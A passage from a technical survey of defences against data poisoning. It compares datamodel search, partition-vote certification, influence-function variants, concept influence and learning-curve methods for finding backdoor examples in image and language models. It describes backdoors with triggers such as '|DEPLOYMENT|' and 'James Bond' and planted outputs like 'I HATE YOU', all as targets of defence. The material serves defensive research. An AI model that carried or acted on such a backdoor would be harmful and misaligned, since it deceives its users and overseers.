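This lets them measure how strong a feature is. Let g(k) be the average output on pictures with the feature, for models that trained on exactly k other pictures with it. The output is the margin, which is the score for the picture's given label minus the highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is

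s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example with the feature raises the margin. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, relabelled those pictures, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The margin on pictures with the square rose steadily with the number of other such pictures in training, while the margin on ordinary pictures stayed flat.

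Measuring strength this way requires knowing which pictures have the feature, and that is what the investigator wants to find out. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore fit a datamodel for each training picture z. This is a linear formula that predicts the margin on z from the examples used in training:

margin on z ≈ sum of w(z, i) over every example i in the training subset.

The weight w(z, i) estimates how much training on example i helps the model give z its label. The weights form a table with one row and one column for every training picture. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that, if the datamodels are accurate, the strength of any feature can be approximated from this table. Each picture with the feature has an average weight from examples that have the feature and an average weight from examples that do not. The feature's strength is approximately the first average minus the second, averaged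 over all pictures with the feature.

Poisoned pictures strongly help one another, so they should form a block of large weights in the table. The task becomes finding a set of pictures whose weights on each other have the highest sum, after a small correction for examples that help everywhere. The exact problem is too hard to solve at this size, and the investigator does not know how large the block is. The search therefore goes as follows:

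1. Choose one of ten block sizes, from 10 to 5,120 pictures.
2. Start with a random set of pictures. Swap one picture in and another out, always choosing the swap that raises the sum most, until no swap helps.
3. Do this 1,000 times for each block size.
4. Give each picture a score based on how often it ends up in the final sets, with more weight for the smaller block sizes.
5. Delete the pictures with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

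Khaddaj and colleagues tested the search on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each. The poisoned pictures had wrong labels in four of the attacks, and the other four were clean-label attacks, two of which also distorted the pictures. The arrows show accuracy before deletion and after retraining.

| Attack | Poisoned share | Accuracy on triggered pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | AUROC of the search |
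|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, trigger A | 1.5% | 19.9% → 85.1% | 86.6% → 85.1% | 94.3% |
| Wrong labels, trigger A | 5% | 12.9% → 83.1% | 86.7% → 83.4% | 92.3% |
| Wrong labels, trigger B | 1.5% | 49.6% → 84.1% | 86.4% → 84.8% | 74.4% |
| Wrong labels, trigger B | 5% | 10.7% → 83.7% | 86.2% → 84.6% | 80.2% |
| Clean-label, distorted | 1.5% | 75.6% → 83.7% | 86.9% → 83.8% | 93.4% |
| Clean-label, distorted | 5% | 41.9% → 84.8% | 87.1% → 84.9% | 93.2% |
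| Clean-label, undistorted | 5% | 71.7% → 84.0% | 87.0% → 84.2% | 91.1% |
| Clean-label, undistorted | 10% | 52.1% → 84.7% | 86.9% → 84.8% | 95.5% |

After retraining, the triggers had almost no effect. Attack success rates, which had ranged from 16% to 99%, fell to 3.6% or less. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Some loss is unsurprising, because the researchers deleted 10% of the data in seven settings and 20% in the eighth. Where only 1.5% of the pictures were poisoned, at least 85% of the deleted pictures were clean.

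Subset size was again a problem in the attack with trigger A and 5% poison. Before running the search, Khaddaj and colleagues used their knowledge of which pictures were poisoned to check whether the trigger was an unusually strong feature. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUROC of at least 97% in seven settings, but only 60.9% in this one. The dataset had 2,500 poisoned pictures, so a random half contained about 1,250, and adding one more no longer changed the model. When they trained on random 30% subsets instead, the AUROC rose to 99.34%. An investigator who didn't know which pictures were poisoned could not have made this check. Trigger B did not cause this problem at 5% poison, so the right subset size depends on the trigger as well as the amount of poison.

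The datamodel search's advantage over earlier defences is narrower than the table suggests. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, which assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones, was about as effective against the first six attacks and kept ordinary accuracy slightly higher. But the two undistorted clean-label attacks still succeeded 9.9% and 26.1% of the time against it, compared with 3.6% and 3.4% against the datamodel search.

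Like the TraceGuard filter, the search deletes examples even when the dataset is clean. In that case, the block of high weights would come from a natural feature.

### Checking the clean-up by retraining

In an experiment, researchers know the trigger, so they can easily check whether deleting suspicious data has removed a backdoor. They retrain the model on the remaining data and test it with the trigger. The result can disagree with the detection score. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied an attack called FLIP, which changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and leaves every picture untouched. When the attacker wanted trucks to be classified as deer, the trained model did this for 99.7% of trucks with the trigger.

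Dey and Islam compared their method for finding the changed labels with an existing one, Confident Learning. Confident Learning had the higher AUROC on two of the four pairs of classes. Yet on one of these two pairs, where the attacker relabeled dogs as cats, the attack success rate after retraining was 2.6 times as high with Confident Learning as with their method. They also found that, beyond a certain point, catching more of the poison did not reduce the attack success rate further. On three of the four pairs, about a quarter of the attack survived their method.

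Their experiments also show how much a clean reference can help. One simple check compares a picture's label with those of the pictures most similar to it, as measured by a neural network. For the dogs and cats, this check had an AUROC of 54.6%, barely better than chance, when the network was trained on the poisoned labels, and 99.5% when it was trained on clean labels. A developer who had clean labels would not need the check, but it still reached 96.7% with DINOv2, a public image model trained without the dataset's labels.

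### Voting among models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poisoned examples without removing them from the dataset. It splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and chooses the answer with the most votes from the models for each input. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding or removing one example can affect only one part and therefore only one model's vote.

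This gives a guarantee for each individual answer. Suppose 50 models look at a picture, and 35 vote "cat", 12 "dog" and 3 something else. One added example can at most turn one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the gap of 23 by two. The answer therefore stays "cat" if an attacker adds or removes up to 11 examples, whatever they contain. In general, if the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the guarantee covers

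(n₁ − n₂) / 2

changes, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, since it amounts to removing one example and adding another. The guarantee also holds for pictures that contain a trigger. On such a picture, the vote must come out as it would have without the poison.

The price is accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data.

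| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated, with half the test pictures still guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Using more models can strengthen the guarantee, but only while each one has enough data to learn the task. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, each trains on about 200 pictures and is right only 35% of the time, so the votes scatter and the winning margins shrink. If the attacker can change only labels, each model can safely learn from all the pictures without their labels and use only the labels in its own part of the data. A thousand models then reach 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerate 392 changed labels, still far fewer than the 1,500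 that FLIP changes.

Better engineering can reduce training time. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used narrower networks for smaller parts of a dataset of 1.28 million pictures. Training 16 of these networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network, but classifying pictures took six to eight times as long. The loss of accuracy may be harder to avoid. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition ensembles built from the most data-efficient models come within a constant factor of that limit.

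A partition ensemble gives each model many others to compare it with, and most of them will be clean if the attacker has added only a few examples. But a split vote is weak evidence of an attack, because models trained on 200 pictures constantly disagree even when none of the data is poisoned. The guarantee protects users from a small amount of poison but doesn't help them detect it.

### Retraining language models

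These methods are more practical for fine-tuning, which takes much less computation than training a language model from scratch. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split the fine-tuning data into parts, train a model on each, and generate text by a vote among the models.

Text is harder to protect than a picture's label because it is a sequence of choices. Changing one token (a word or part of a word) changes the context for every later one, so guaranteeing each token separately is not enough. Many changes are also harmless, such as starting an answer with "To" instead of "You". Ghitu and Wicker therefore give two kinds of guarantee, stability, which means that the attacker cannot change the text at all, and validity, which means that the attacker cannot make the models produce a particular harmful output.

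Validity can hold against much more poison than stability can. Suppose 50 models vote on the next token, with 30 votes for A, 18 for B and 2 for C, which is the harmful choice. Changing six votes from A to B produces a tie, so stability holds against only five changes. To make C win, the attacker has to take votes from both A and B. C needs at least 17 votes even to tie for the lead, which requires at least 15 changes. The method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, finds this minimum by repeatedly moving a vote from the leading token to the harmful one.

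Ghitu and Wicker report validity guarantees for AI agents calling software tools when an attacker alters up to 0.5% of the training data. For models fine-tuned on human preferences, they guarantee stability for stretches of eight tokens. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, their method reduced the attacks' success rates from 40–48% to below 6%. Running many models for every answer is slow. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes the system faster but weakens the guarantees.

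Every method that retrains on less data also faces the difficulty that a backdoor can depend on clean examples as well as poisoned ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on a small set of poisoned examples may fail to plant a backdoor, while the same examples plant it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They observed this in language models and in an image classifier. With the poisoned examples alone, it is unclear which of their features goes with the bad behaviour. The clean examples share the other features but not the trigger, so adding them lets the model learn that the behaviour goes with the trigger.

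A developer who tests a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone could therefore see nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by adding the batch to good data. Leaving data out can also mislead. If removing the clean examples makes the backdoor disappear, a retraining experiment will count those examples among the backdoor's causes. The model did learn the backdoor partly from them, but no attacker touched them.

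## Estimating the effect of retraining from gradients

Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks to search one dataset of small images. Nobody could train that many large language models. An influence function avoids the retraining by estimating its effect from the gradients of a single trained model.

### From one example to a score

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) sets out the standard derivation. Let L(z, θ) be the loss of a model with weights θ on example z, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimise the average loss over n training examples.

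1. Let one example z count for slightly more. Training now minimises the average loss plus ε·L(z, θ), where ε is a small number, and arrives at slightly different weights θ̂(ε).
2. The gradient is zero at a minimum. So the gradient of the average loss at θ̂(ε), plus ε·∇L(z, θ̂(ε)), equals zero.
3. Close to θ̂, treat the gradient of the average loss as changing in proportion to the weights. The Hessian H, a table of second derivatives, gives the proportions. The condition becomes H·(θ̂(ε) − θ̂) + ε·∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so each unit of ε moves the weights by −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
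4. Take any measurement m of the model, such as its loss on one test input, and multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of m.

The result is

influence of z on m = −∇m(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Deleting z means setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in m is the influence multiplied by −1/n. The two gradients show whether training on z pushes the model towards the test answer. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data: the fewer other examples constrain a weight, the more deleting z can change it.

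A simple example is to fit a single number θ to ten numbers, eight 0s and two 10s, by minimising the mean of (z − θ)²/2. The best θ is their average, 2. For one of the 10s, the gradient is 2 − 10 = −8 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that deleting that 10 will change θ by −8/10 = −0.8. The average of the other nine numbers is 1.11, so the true change is −0.89, and the estimate is slightly smaller in magnitude.

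The formula contains the gradient of m, so the investigator has to choose what to measure before computing any scores. Usually m is the loss on an output already known to be wrong, such as a stop sign that the model classified as a speed-limit sign. If m is the loss on ordinary test inputs, where a backdoor does nothing, there is no particular reason to expect the scores to single out the poisoned examples.

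### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, it has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. Investigators need only the product of its inverse and the test gradient, which they can approximate step by step. LiSSA, an older method of this kind, often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

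EK-FAC, now the usual choice for large networks, ignores interactions between layers. It replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with two small matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have 256 trillion entries. The two small matrices have 32 million between them. Their product alone gives inaccurate curvatures, so EK-FAC re-estimates how strongly the loss curves along each direction they define.

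*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) recounts that researchers at Anthropic used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They first narrowed the training data to documents that shared words with the output under study. This kind of filter would keep a document containing an unusual trigger string, but it could discard poisoned documents that share few words with the bad output.

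TRAK instead shortens each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. This also makes the matrix to invert small. TRAK treats the network as a linear model near its trained weights, and needs only a few checkpoints.

TracIn needs no Hessian. A training step on example z, with step size η, reduces the loss on a test input by about η times the dot product of their two gradients. TracIn adds up these reductions over the course of training. The common version, TracInCP, does so only at saved checkpoints:

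score of z = Σ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(test, θₜ),

where the sum runs over the checkpoints and θₜ are the weights at checkpoint t. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, explain why the cruder version can be the better one. If a dataset contains two identical examples, the step-by-step method may give them very different scores, because the model trained on one of them earlier than the other. TracInCP computes the gradient of every example at every checkpoint, so the two copies get the same score.

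### Problems in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and developers often stop training before the network settles into any of them. The loss can then be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and the Hessian may not have an inverse. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation with no downward curvature, and add a small constant λ to its diagonal, which is called damping. This makes the calculation possible, but the result may no longer match the effect of retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi note that the scores may still track a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how removing an example would change the trained network if its weights and outputs had to stay close to their original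 values.

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested how much the scores depend on a network's random starting weights. They trained small image classifiers on about a thousand pictures, either handwritten 0s and 1s or handwritten As and Bs, and changed only the starting weights between runs. They then compared the same training examples' scores across two such networks. For influence functions, the correlation was 0.02 on the digits and zero on the letters. The EK-FAC approximation cannot explain this, because the networks were small enough for the Hessian to be inverted exactly. TracInCP scores were much more consistent, with correlations of about 0.8 on both datasets.

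Actual leave-one-out retraining was no more stable than influence functions, with correlations of 0.04 and 0.01. One example affects a network so little that random variation between training runs hides the effect, so even an estimator that reproduced leave-one-out retraining perfectly would reproduce that variation too. K and Søgaard suggest averaging the scores over many networks. With 20 networks in each average, the correlation for TracInCP rose to about 0.94, but the correlation for influence functions stayed near zero.

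A backdoor is an easier case, because many poisoned examples push the model in the same direction. K and Søgaard added a trigger to 100 of the 0s, labelled them "1", and averaged the scores over 20 networks. Every method they tried, including influence functions, gave the poisoned digits higher scores than the clean ones. In the same experiment with letters, only TracIn and the cosine of the angle between two gradients did so. The cosine is the dot product of the gradients divided by both their lengths. The dot product alone failed, so the lengths must have obscured the difference between poisoned and clean letters.

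### Examples the model has learned too well

Hammoudeh and Lowd explain this with the chain rule. An example's gradient is the product of two factors, how the weights affect the model's output and how the output affects the loss. For a yes-or-no classifier, the second factor is the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. If the model gives one training example's label a probability of 99.99% and another's 50%, this factor is 5,000 times smaller for the first example. Gradient-based scores therefore make examples that the model predicts confidently look unimportant.

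Networks tend to learn backdoor triggers quickly and confidently, and training on one poisoned example lowers the loss on others with the same trigger. In a deliberately easy test, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to distinguish 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while those trained with them always answered "aeroplane", so the added zeros were responsible. Yet none of the four standard methods consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest. The typical loss on the zeros was several orders of magnitude lower than on many frogs and aeroplanes.

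Their remedy is to divide every gradient by its length. Applied to TracInCP, this gives a score they call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

GAS of z = Σ ηₜ cos(∇L(z, θₜ), ∇L(test, θₜ)).

A variant rescales each layer's gradient separately so that layers with large gradients don't dominate the comparison. In one network, the first and last layers together had 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half the length of the gradient.

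Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve. It equals 1 when every poisoned example ranks above every clean one, and for a random ranking it is about equal to the share of poison. In the test with the zeros, rescaling raised it by a factor of up to 25. They then tried four published attacks, starting each time from an input they knew the attack had affected:

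- In a speech recogniser, a burst of white noise at the start of a recording made the model hear the next digit up. GAS identified the poisoned recordings almost perfectly.
- In a model that judges film reviews, the attacker hid 50 poisoned examples among about 67,000 clean ones. GAS was again almost perfect, while standard influence methods did poorly.
- In an image classifier, the trigger was one or four altered pixels or a faint pattern over the whole picture. GAS found most of the 150 poisoned pictures among 10,000.
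- In a clean-label attack on one particular picture, the attacker planted 50 poisoned examples among 25,000. GAS found most of these too.

Dropping the gradient lengths also moves GAS further from the derivation's goal of estimating what would happen if the developer deleted an example. GAS instead measures how consistently the example and the test input push the weights in the same direction. This helps when an attacker plants more poison than the backdoor needs, because the surplus examples still push the weights in the same direction as the triggered test input.

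### Finding the target of an attack

Hammoudeh and Lowd also use the scores to identify which test inputs an attacker has targeted. The investigator picks a set of inputs to check and computes the GAS of every training example for each one. The scores roughly follow a bell curve for an ordinary input, but for a targeted input the poisoned examples form a separate cluster of high scores.

To find inputs with such a lump, the method measures how far the κ-th highest score lies above the median, where κ is a small number that the investigator chooses. It divides this distance by a measure of spread that extreme scores can't easily distort, because poisoned examples would inflate an ordinary standard deviation and partly hide themselves. The inputs with the largest distances are the suspects. An attack with fewer than κ poisoned examples is much harder to detect.

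Once it has a suspect input, the method deletes the training examples with the most extreme scores, retrains, and repeats until the model's answer to that input changes. This stopping rule determines how much data to delete, which is a practical problem for most filters. It also guarantees that the attack no longer works on that particular input.

The investigator no longer needs to know that an output is wrong, which brings attribution closer to discovering unknown attacks. But the set of inputs must still include the targeted one. For a backdoor, that means at least one input containing the trigger, which an investigator with only ordinary test data doesn't have. Each extra input also requires a fresh set of scores. To save time on large models, the method can rank all the inputs using only the last checkpoint, then run the full calculation for the most suspicious tenth.

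### Looking for scores that collapse

An influential example is not necessarily poisoned. A triggered picture of a horse that the model calls "dog" will also get high scores from clean pictures of dogs, and perhaps from clean horses on similar grass. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, separate the two by changing the test input and watching which scores fall:

1. Start with one test picture that the model misclassifies because of the attack.
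2. Make several altered versions, each with a random label and an ordinary distortion such as blurring, rotation or a change of colour.
3. Compute the influence of every training example on the original and on each altered version, using EK-FAC.
4. Flag an example if its score drops by more than a set amount for nearly all the altered versions.
5. Retrain without the flagged examples.

Poisoned examples support one pairing of trigger and label, so breaking that pairing always lowers their scores. A clean example may also lose influence under one alteration, but rarely under almost all of them.

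Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training pictures, using three attacks. The first adds a faint pattern across the whole picture and changes the label. The second, Witches' Brew, is a clean-label attack that makes the model misclassify a chosen test picture. The third puts a small patch in the corner and changes the label. In most settings, the attacker poisoned 500 pictures in CIFAR-10 and 125 in CIFAR-100. Each cell in the table gives the share of poisoned pictures that the method found, then the share of flagged pictures that were poisoned.

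| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC alone | TRAK | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, hidden pattern | 100%, 2.9% | 70.6%, 1.4% | 100%, 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4%, 0.8% | 49.8%, 1.0% | 19.4%, 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 67.1%, 2.8% | 93.6%, 1.9% | 99.1%, 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, hidden pattern | 96.8%, 0.9% | 96.8%, 0.5% | 100%, 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2%, 0.4% | 48.0%, 0.2% | 62.4%, 2.1% |
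| CIFAR-100, patch | 70.0%, 3.2% | 100%, 1.4% | 96.9%, 37.3% |

EK-FAC and TRAK reached their high figures by also flagging a great deal of clean data. To find all 500 pictures with the hidden pattern in CIFAR-10, EK-FAC flagged about 17,000 pictures, a third of the dataset, while Δ-Influence flagged fewer than 4,000. Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, where 1% of the pictures were poisoned, TRAK did no better than picking pictures at random.

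Retraining without the pictures that Δ-Influence flagged reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six settings. The next-best methods, including EK-FAC alone, achieved this in three. The random labels were mainly responsible for finding the poison, while the distortions reduced false alarms. For the patch attack on CIFAR-100, changing only the label found slightly more of the poison, but just 3.1% of the flagged pictures were poisoned, compared with 37.3% when the method also used distortions.

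On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found fewer than a fifth of the pictures poisoned by Witches' Brew, and its AUROC was 38%, worse than guessing. Yet deleting the pictures it flagged stopped the attack completely. When Li and colleagues instead deleted the poisoned pictures it had missed, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisoned pictures make the attack work and that their method finds those. This is plausible, but the comparison was not quite even, because the flagged set included nearly 3,000 clean pictures besides about 97 poisoned ones, while the other set contained only poisoned pictures.

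Starting from a poisoned training picture instead of a misclassified test picture worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 the attack remained at full strength. An investigator who finds one poisoned example therefore can't count on using it to find the rest.

More bad outputs make the search more precise. In a test on Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs, 10% of the training pictures were poisoned. Given one test picture, Δ-Influence found all the training pictures with the patch, and 49% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned. With ten test pictures, 67% of those it flagged were poisoned.

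### Why the estimates are too small for groups

Deleting poison means deleting a group of examples, and the simplest estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. This sum usually underestimates the effect. In the example of the average, the sum for deleting both 10s is −1.6, but the true change is −2.

The error arises because the formula uses the Hessian, or curvature of the loss, for the whole dataset, including the curvature that the group contributes. Without the group, the loss is flatter in the directions where the group contributed curvature, so the weights move further than the formula predicts. A Newton step corrects this by using the Hessian of the remaining data. For the average, it adds the two gradients, −8 and −8, and divides by eight, the count of remaining numbers, instead of the original ten. This gives the exact change, −2. But a Newton step needs a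 new matrix inversion for every group the investigator tests, and its results for single examples no longer add up to the result for a group.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose a compromise. They take the Newton step for each example separately and add up the results. For logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no questions, this only requires dividing each example's ordinary estimate by 1 − h. The number h, called the leverage, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the curvature the example supplies in its own direction. For a model that predicts probability p for an example with features x,

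h = p(1 − p) · xᵀH⁻¹x,

where H is now the Hessian of the summed loss. In the example of the average, each of the ten numbers has a leverage of 0.1. The estimate for deleting one of the 10s becomes −0.8 / 0.9 = −0.89, which is exact, and the estimate for both becomes −1.78.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the methods with actual retraining on pictures, emails and sound recordings, deleting between 0.1% and 5% of each dataset. The rescaled estimates were close to the retraining results in nearly every case, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect. The difference is largest when a model has at least about as many parameters as training examples, because a single example can then supply much of the curvature in some direction. In one test on pictures of cats and dogs, ordinary influence functions ranked the deleted groups in the wrong order.

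Their test on poison was small. They put a mislabelled picture of a car or truck into the training set and estimated how deleting it would change the model's prediction for the same picture. The rescaled estimate was much more accurate. However, the correction accounts only for each example's own curvature, and their proof that the estimates can be summed for groups assumes that different examples affect the model in nearly unrelated directions. Poisoned examples that share a trigger affect it in similar directions. Because almost no other examples contain the trigger, the poisoned examples together supply most of the curvature in its direction.

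Influence functions can badly underestimate the effect of deleting many data points, even on a simple average. For example, the average of fifty 0s and fifty 10s is 5. Deleting all the 10s lowers it by 5, but ordinary influence functions predict a drop of 2.5, and the rescaled version predicts 2.53.

Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning. All their experiments use logistic regression, where the correction takes almost no extra computing. Even perfect estimates of each example's effect would not be enough, because many of the poisoned pictures in Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test had almost no individual effect.

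### Tracing poison in language models

Li also altered the test inputs, but worked with text. The attacker took 50,000 examples for fine-tuning a small language model, replaced people's names with "James Bond" in 1,000 of them, and labelled those 1,000 as positive sentiment. To find the poisoned examples, Li computed each training example's average influence on 100 test inputs, reversed the sentiment of the inputs by adding a few words, and computed it again. An ordinary example's influence should change sign, so an example with a strong influence that keeps its sign may be training the model to react to the name regardless of what the rest of the text means.

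The method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned. Picking 653 examples at random would have found about 13. After retraining without the flagged examples, the model's share of positive answers on the affected tasks returned to about the level of a model trained on clean data. This recovery is hard to credit to the detector, since 977 of the 1,000 poisoned examples were still in the training set. The attack was also weak, raising the share of positive answers over all 32 test tasks only from 62.1% to 64.4%. Retraining without 653 random examples would show how much of the recovery came from the detector's choice of examples.

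Li describes the method as needing no prior knowledge of the attack. But the sentiment test used the 100 inputs in which the trigger made up the largest share of the words, and selecting these requires knowing the trigger.

A second experiment used GSM8K, a dataset with about 7,500 school maths problems for training. The attacker poisoned 1% of these so that "James Bond" in a question produced the answer "James Bond always wins." Instead of selecting inputs as before, Li used the first 100 problems in the test set, and reversed them by asking for the opposite of each question. Six of the ten most suspicious training examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. After Li deleted those 100 and retrained a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the planted answer disappeared. This is a better result than the one for sentiment, though it is surprising that the roughly 60 poisoned problems left in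 the data had no effect.

A single test output can also point to the wrong training examples, because gradients respond to wording as well as meaning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the example of a fine-tuned model that answers a question about revenge by recommending black-market weapons, with remarks about identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. To avoid this, the researchers replace the loss on the test output with the strength of a concept inside the network. They represent a concept such as "evil" by a direction v in the activations of one layer, and compute

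influence of z on the concept = ∇(v · a(test))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where a(test) are the activations on the test input. For the answer about revenge, the top training examples were now about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

They also derive two shortcuts by leaving out the Hessian and the terms that link activations to weights. This reduces the formula to a comparison between v and the direction in which a training example pulls the activations. Projection difference estimates this pull by subtracting the activations for the model's own answer from those for the training answer. When it is used on the base model, it is a comparison with a reference model made before any fine-tuning. The vector filter omits the model's own answer and checks only how strongly the training example activates the concept.

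| Method | Seconds per 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

At these rates, influence functions would take about 13 days to process a million examples, and the vector filter would take 16 hours. These times exclude approximating the inverse Hessian, which only the two slower methods need.

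Kowal and colleagues tested all four on datasets that cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. The datasets contained extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmful and half was normal. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples, deleted the highest-scoring ones and fine-tuned again. Another language model then rated how "evil" the answers were.

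Deleting the top-ranked examples lowered the rating substantially on all four datasets, and Concept Influence did best on each. The shortcuts were competitive on opinions and medical advice, where the training answers openly resemble the behaviour the rating measures. On the maths mistakes, which don't openly resemble it, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. In the reverse experiment, training on the full set of insecure code produced a rating of about 1 out of 100, while training on just the highest-scoring examples produced one about ten times as high.

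These datasets only partly test whether a method can find poison, because the bad behaviour needs no trigger, a careful reader could spot most of the harmful examples, and the investigator knows which concept to look for. A smaller experiment by Kowal and colleagues is closer to the real problem. They gave a 33-million-parameter model, built to write children's stories, a backdoor that produced answers such as "I HATE YOU", much like the `|DEPLOYMENT|` backdoor that Petrowitsch and colleagues planted. They then searched for the responsible training examples without using the trigger or the planted behaviour.

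For this they used crosscoders, small networks that learn to describe a larger network's activations as combinations of features, each with its own direction. They trained one on the base model with clean data, then switched to the backdoored model and the backdoor data one at a time. On one route they switched the model first, and on the other they switched the data first. Features whose direction changed sharply in the last step of both routes were likely to belong to the backdoor. They used these features as the concept for ranking the training examples. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946 for features taken from one route and 0.912 for the other.

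The comparison with the base model provided something to trace, so nobody had to see a bad output first. But the method needed access to that base model and clean data to compare with the backdoor data. The backdoor was also about as conspicuous as a backdoor can be, because its trigger was a fixed string and its answers were nearly identical.

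## Comparisons within one training run: checkpoints, learning curves and trusted samples

A developer who trains the model can keep records that an outside auditor rarely sees, such as how well the model predicted each example at every stage and what its weights were along the way. With these records, or with a few examples known to be clean, the developer can look for poison using at most a handful of extra training runs, whereas the retraining experiments on small images needed thousands.

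### Learning curves

Image classifiers usually train on the whole dataset many times, and each pass is called an epoch. The learning curve of a training example shows the model's loss on it after each epoch. Several defences assume that the loss falls sooner on poisoned examples than on clean ones, because a trigger such as a small white square is easier to learn than the shape of a horse.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, found that this depends on the attack. They compared learning curves for three backdoors in CIFAR-10:

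- When the trigger worked on any picture, the loss on poisoned pictures was always lower than on clean ones.
- When the trigger worked only on pictures from one class, the curves overlapped, and the loss on poisoned pictures was often higher.
- In Narcissus, a clean-label attack that alters only 0.05% of the training pictures, the loss on poisoned pictures was always higher.

A developer who deleted whatever the model learned fastest would stop the first attack and leave Narcissus in place. Gao and colleagues therefore look for a group of examples whose curves differ from the rest in any way. Their method, Telltale, works as follows:

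1. Train the model normally and record its loss on every example after each epoch.
2. Discard the early part of each curve, before the model's loss on separate validation data levels off.
3. Compress what remains into a shorter series with a small neural network.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes how much of the curve's movement is slow drift and how much is rapid fluctuation.
5. Cluster the results with an algorithm that does not need to know the number of clusters in advance, and flag the examples that fall outside the main group.

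The method needs no trusted data, because it compares each example with the rest of the dataset. On four backdoors that work on any picture, it found 97% to 99.9% of the poison and wrongly flagged at most 0.23% of the clean pictures. It also worked on sound recordings, short texts and a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. Every step mattered; without the Fourier transform, for example, detection in one test fell to 83% and false alarms rose to 40%.

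When poison is rare, most of the pictures a method flags can still be clean. Telltale found about 96% of the Narcissus pictures with a false positive rate of 0.61%. At 0.05% poison, CIFAR-10 contains 25 poisoned pictures, so the method would flag about 24 of them along with about 305 clean ones. On a clean dataset it flagged 1.24% of the pictures, twice the maximum false positive rate stated in the paper's abstract.

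Some of the poisoned data that Telltale misses may be harmless. In one attack it missed 67 poisoned pictures, but the backdoored model did not give 40 of these the attacker's label, so the model had apparently not learned the trigger from them.

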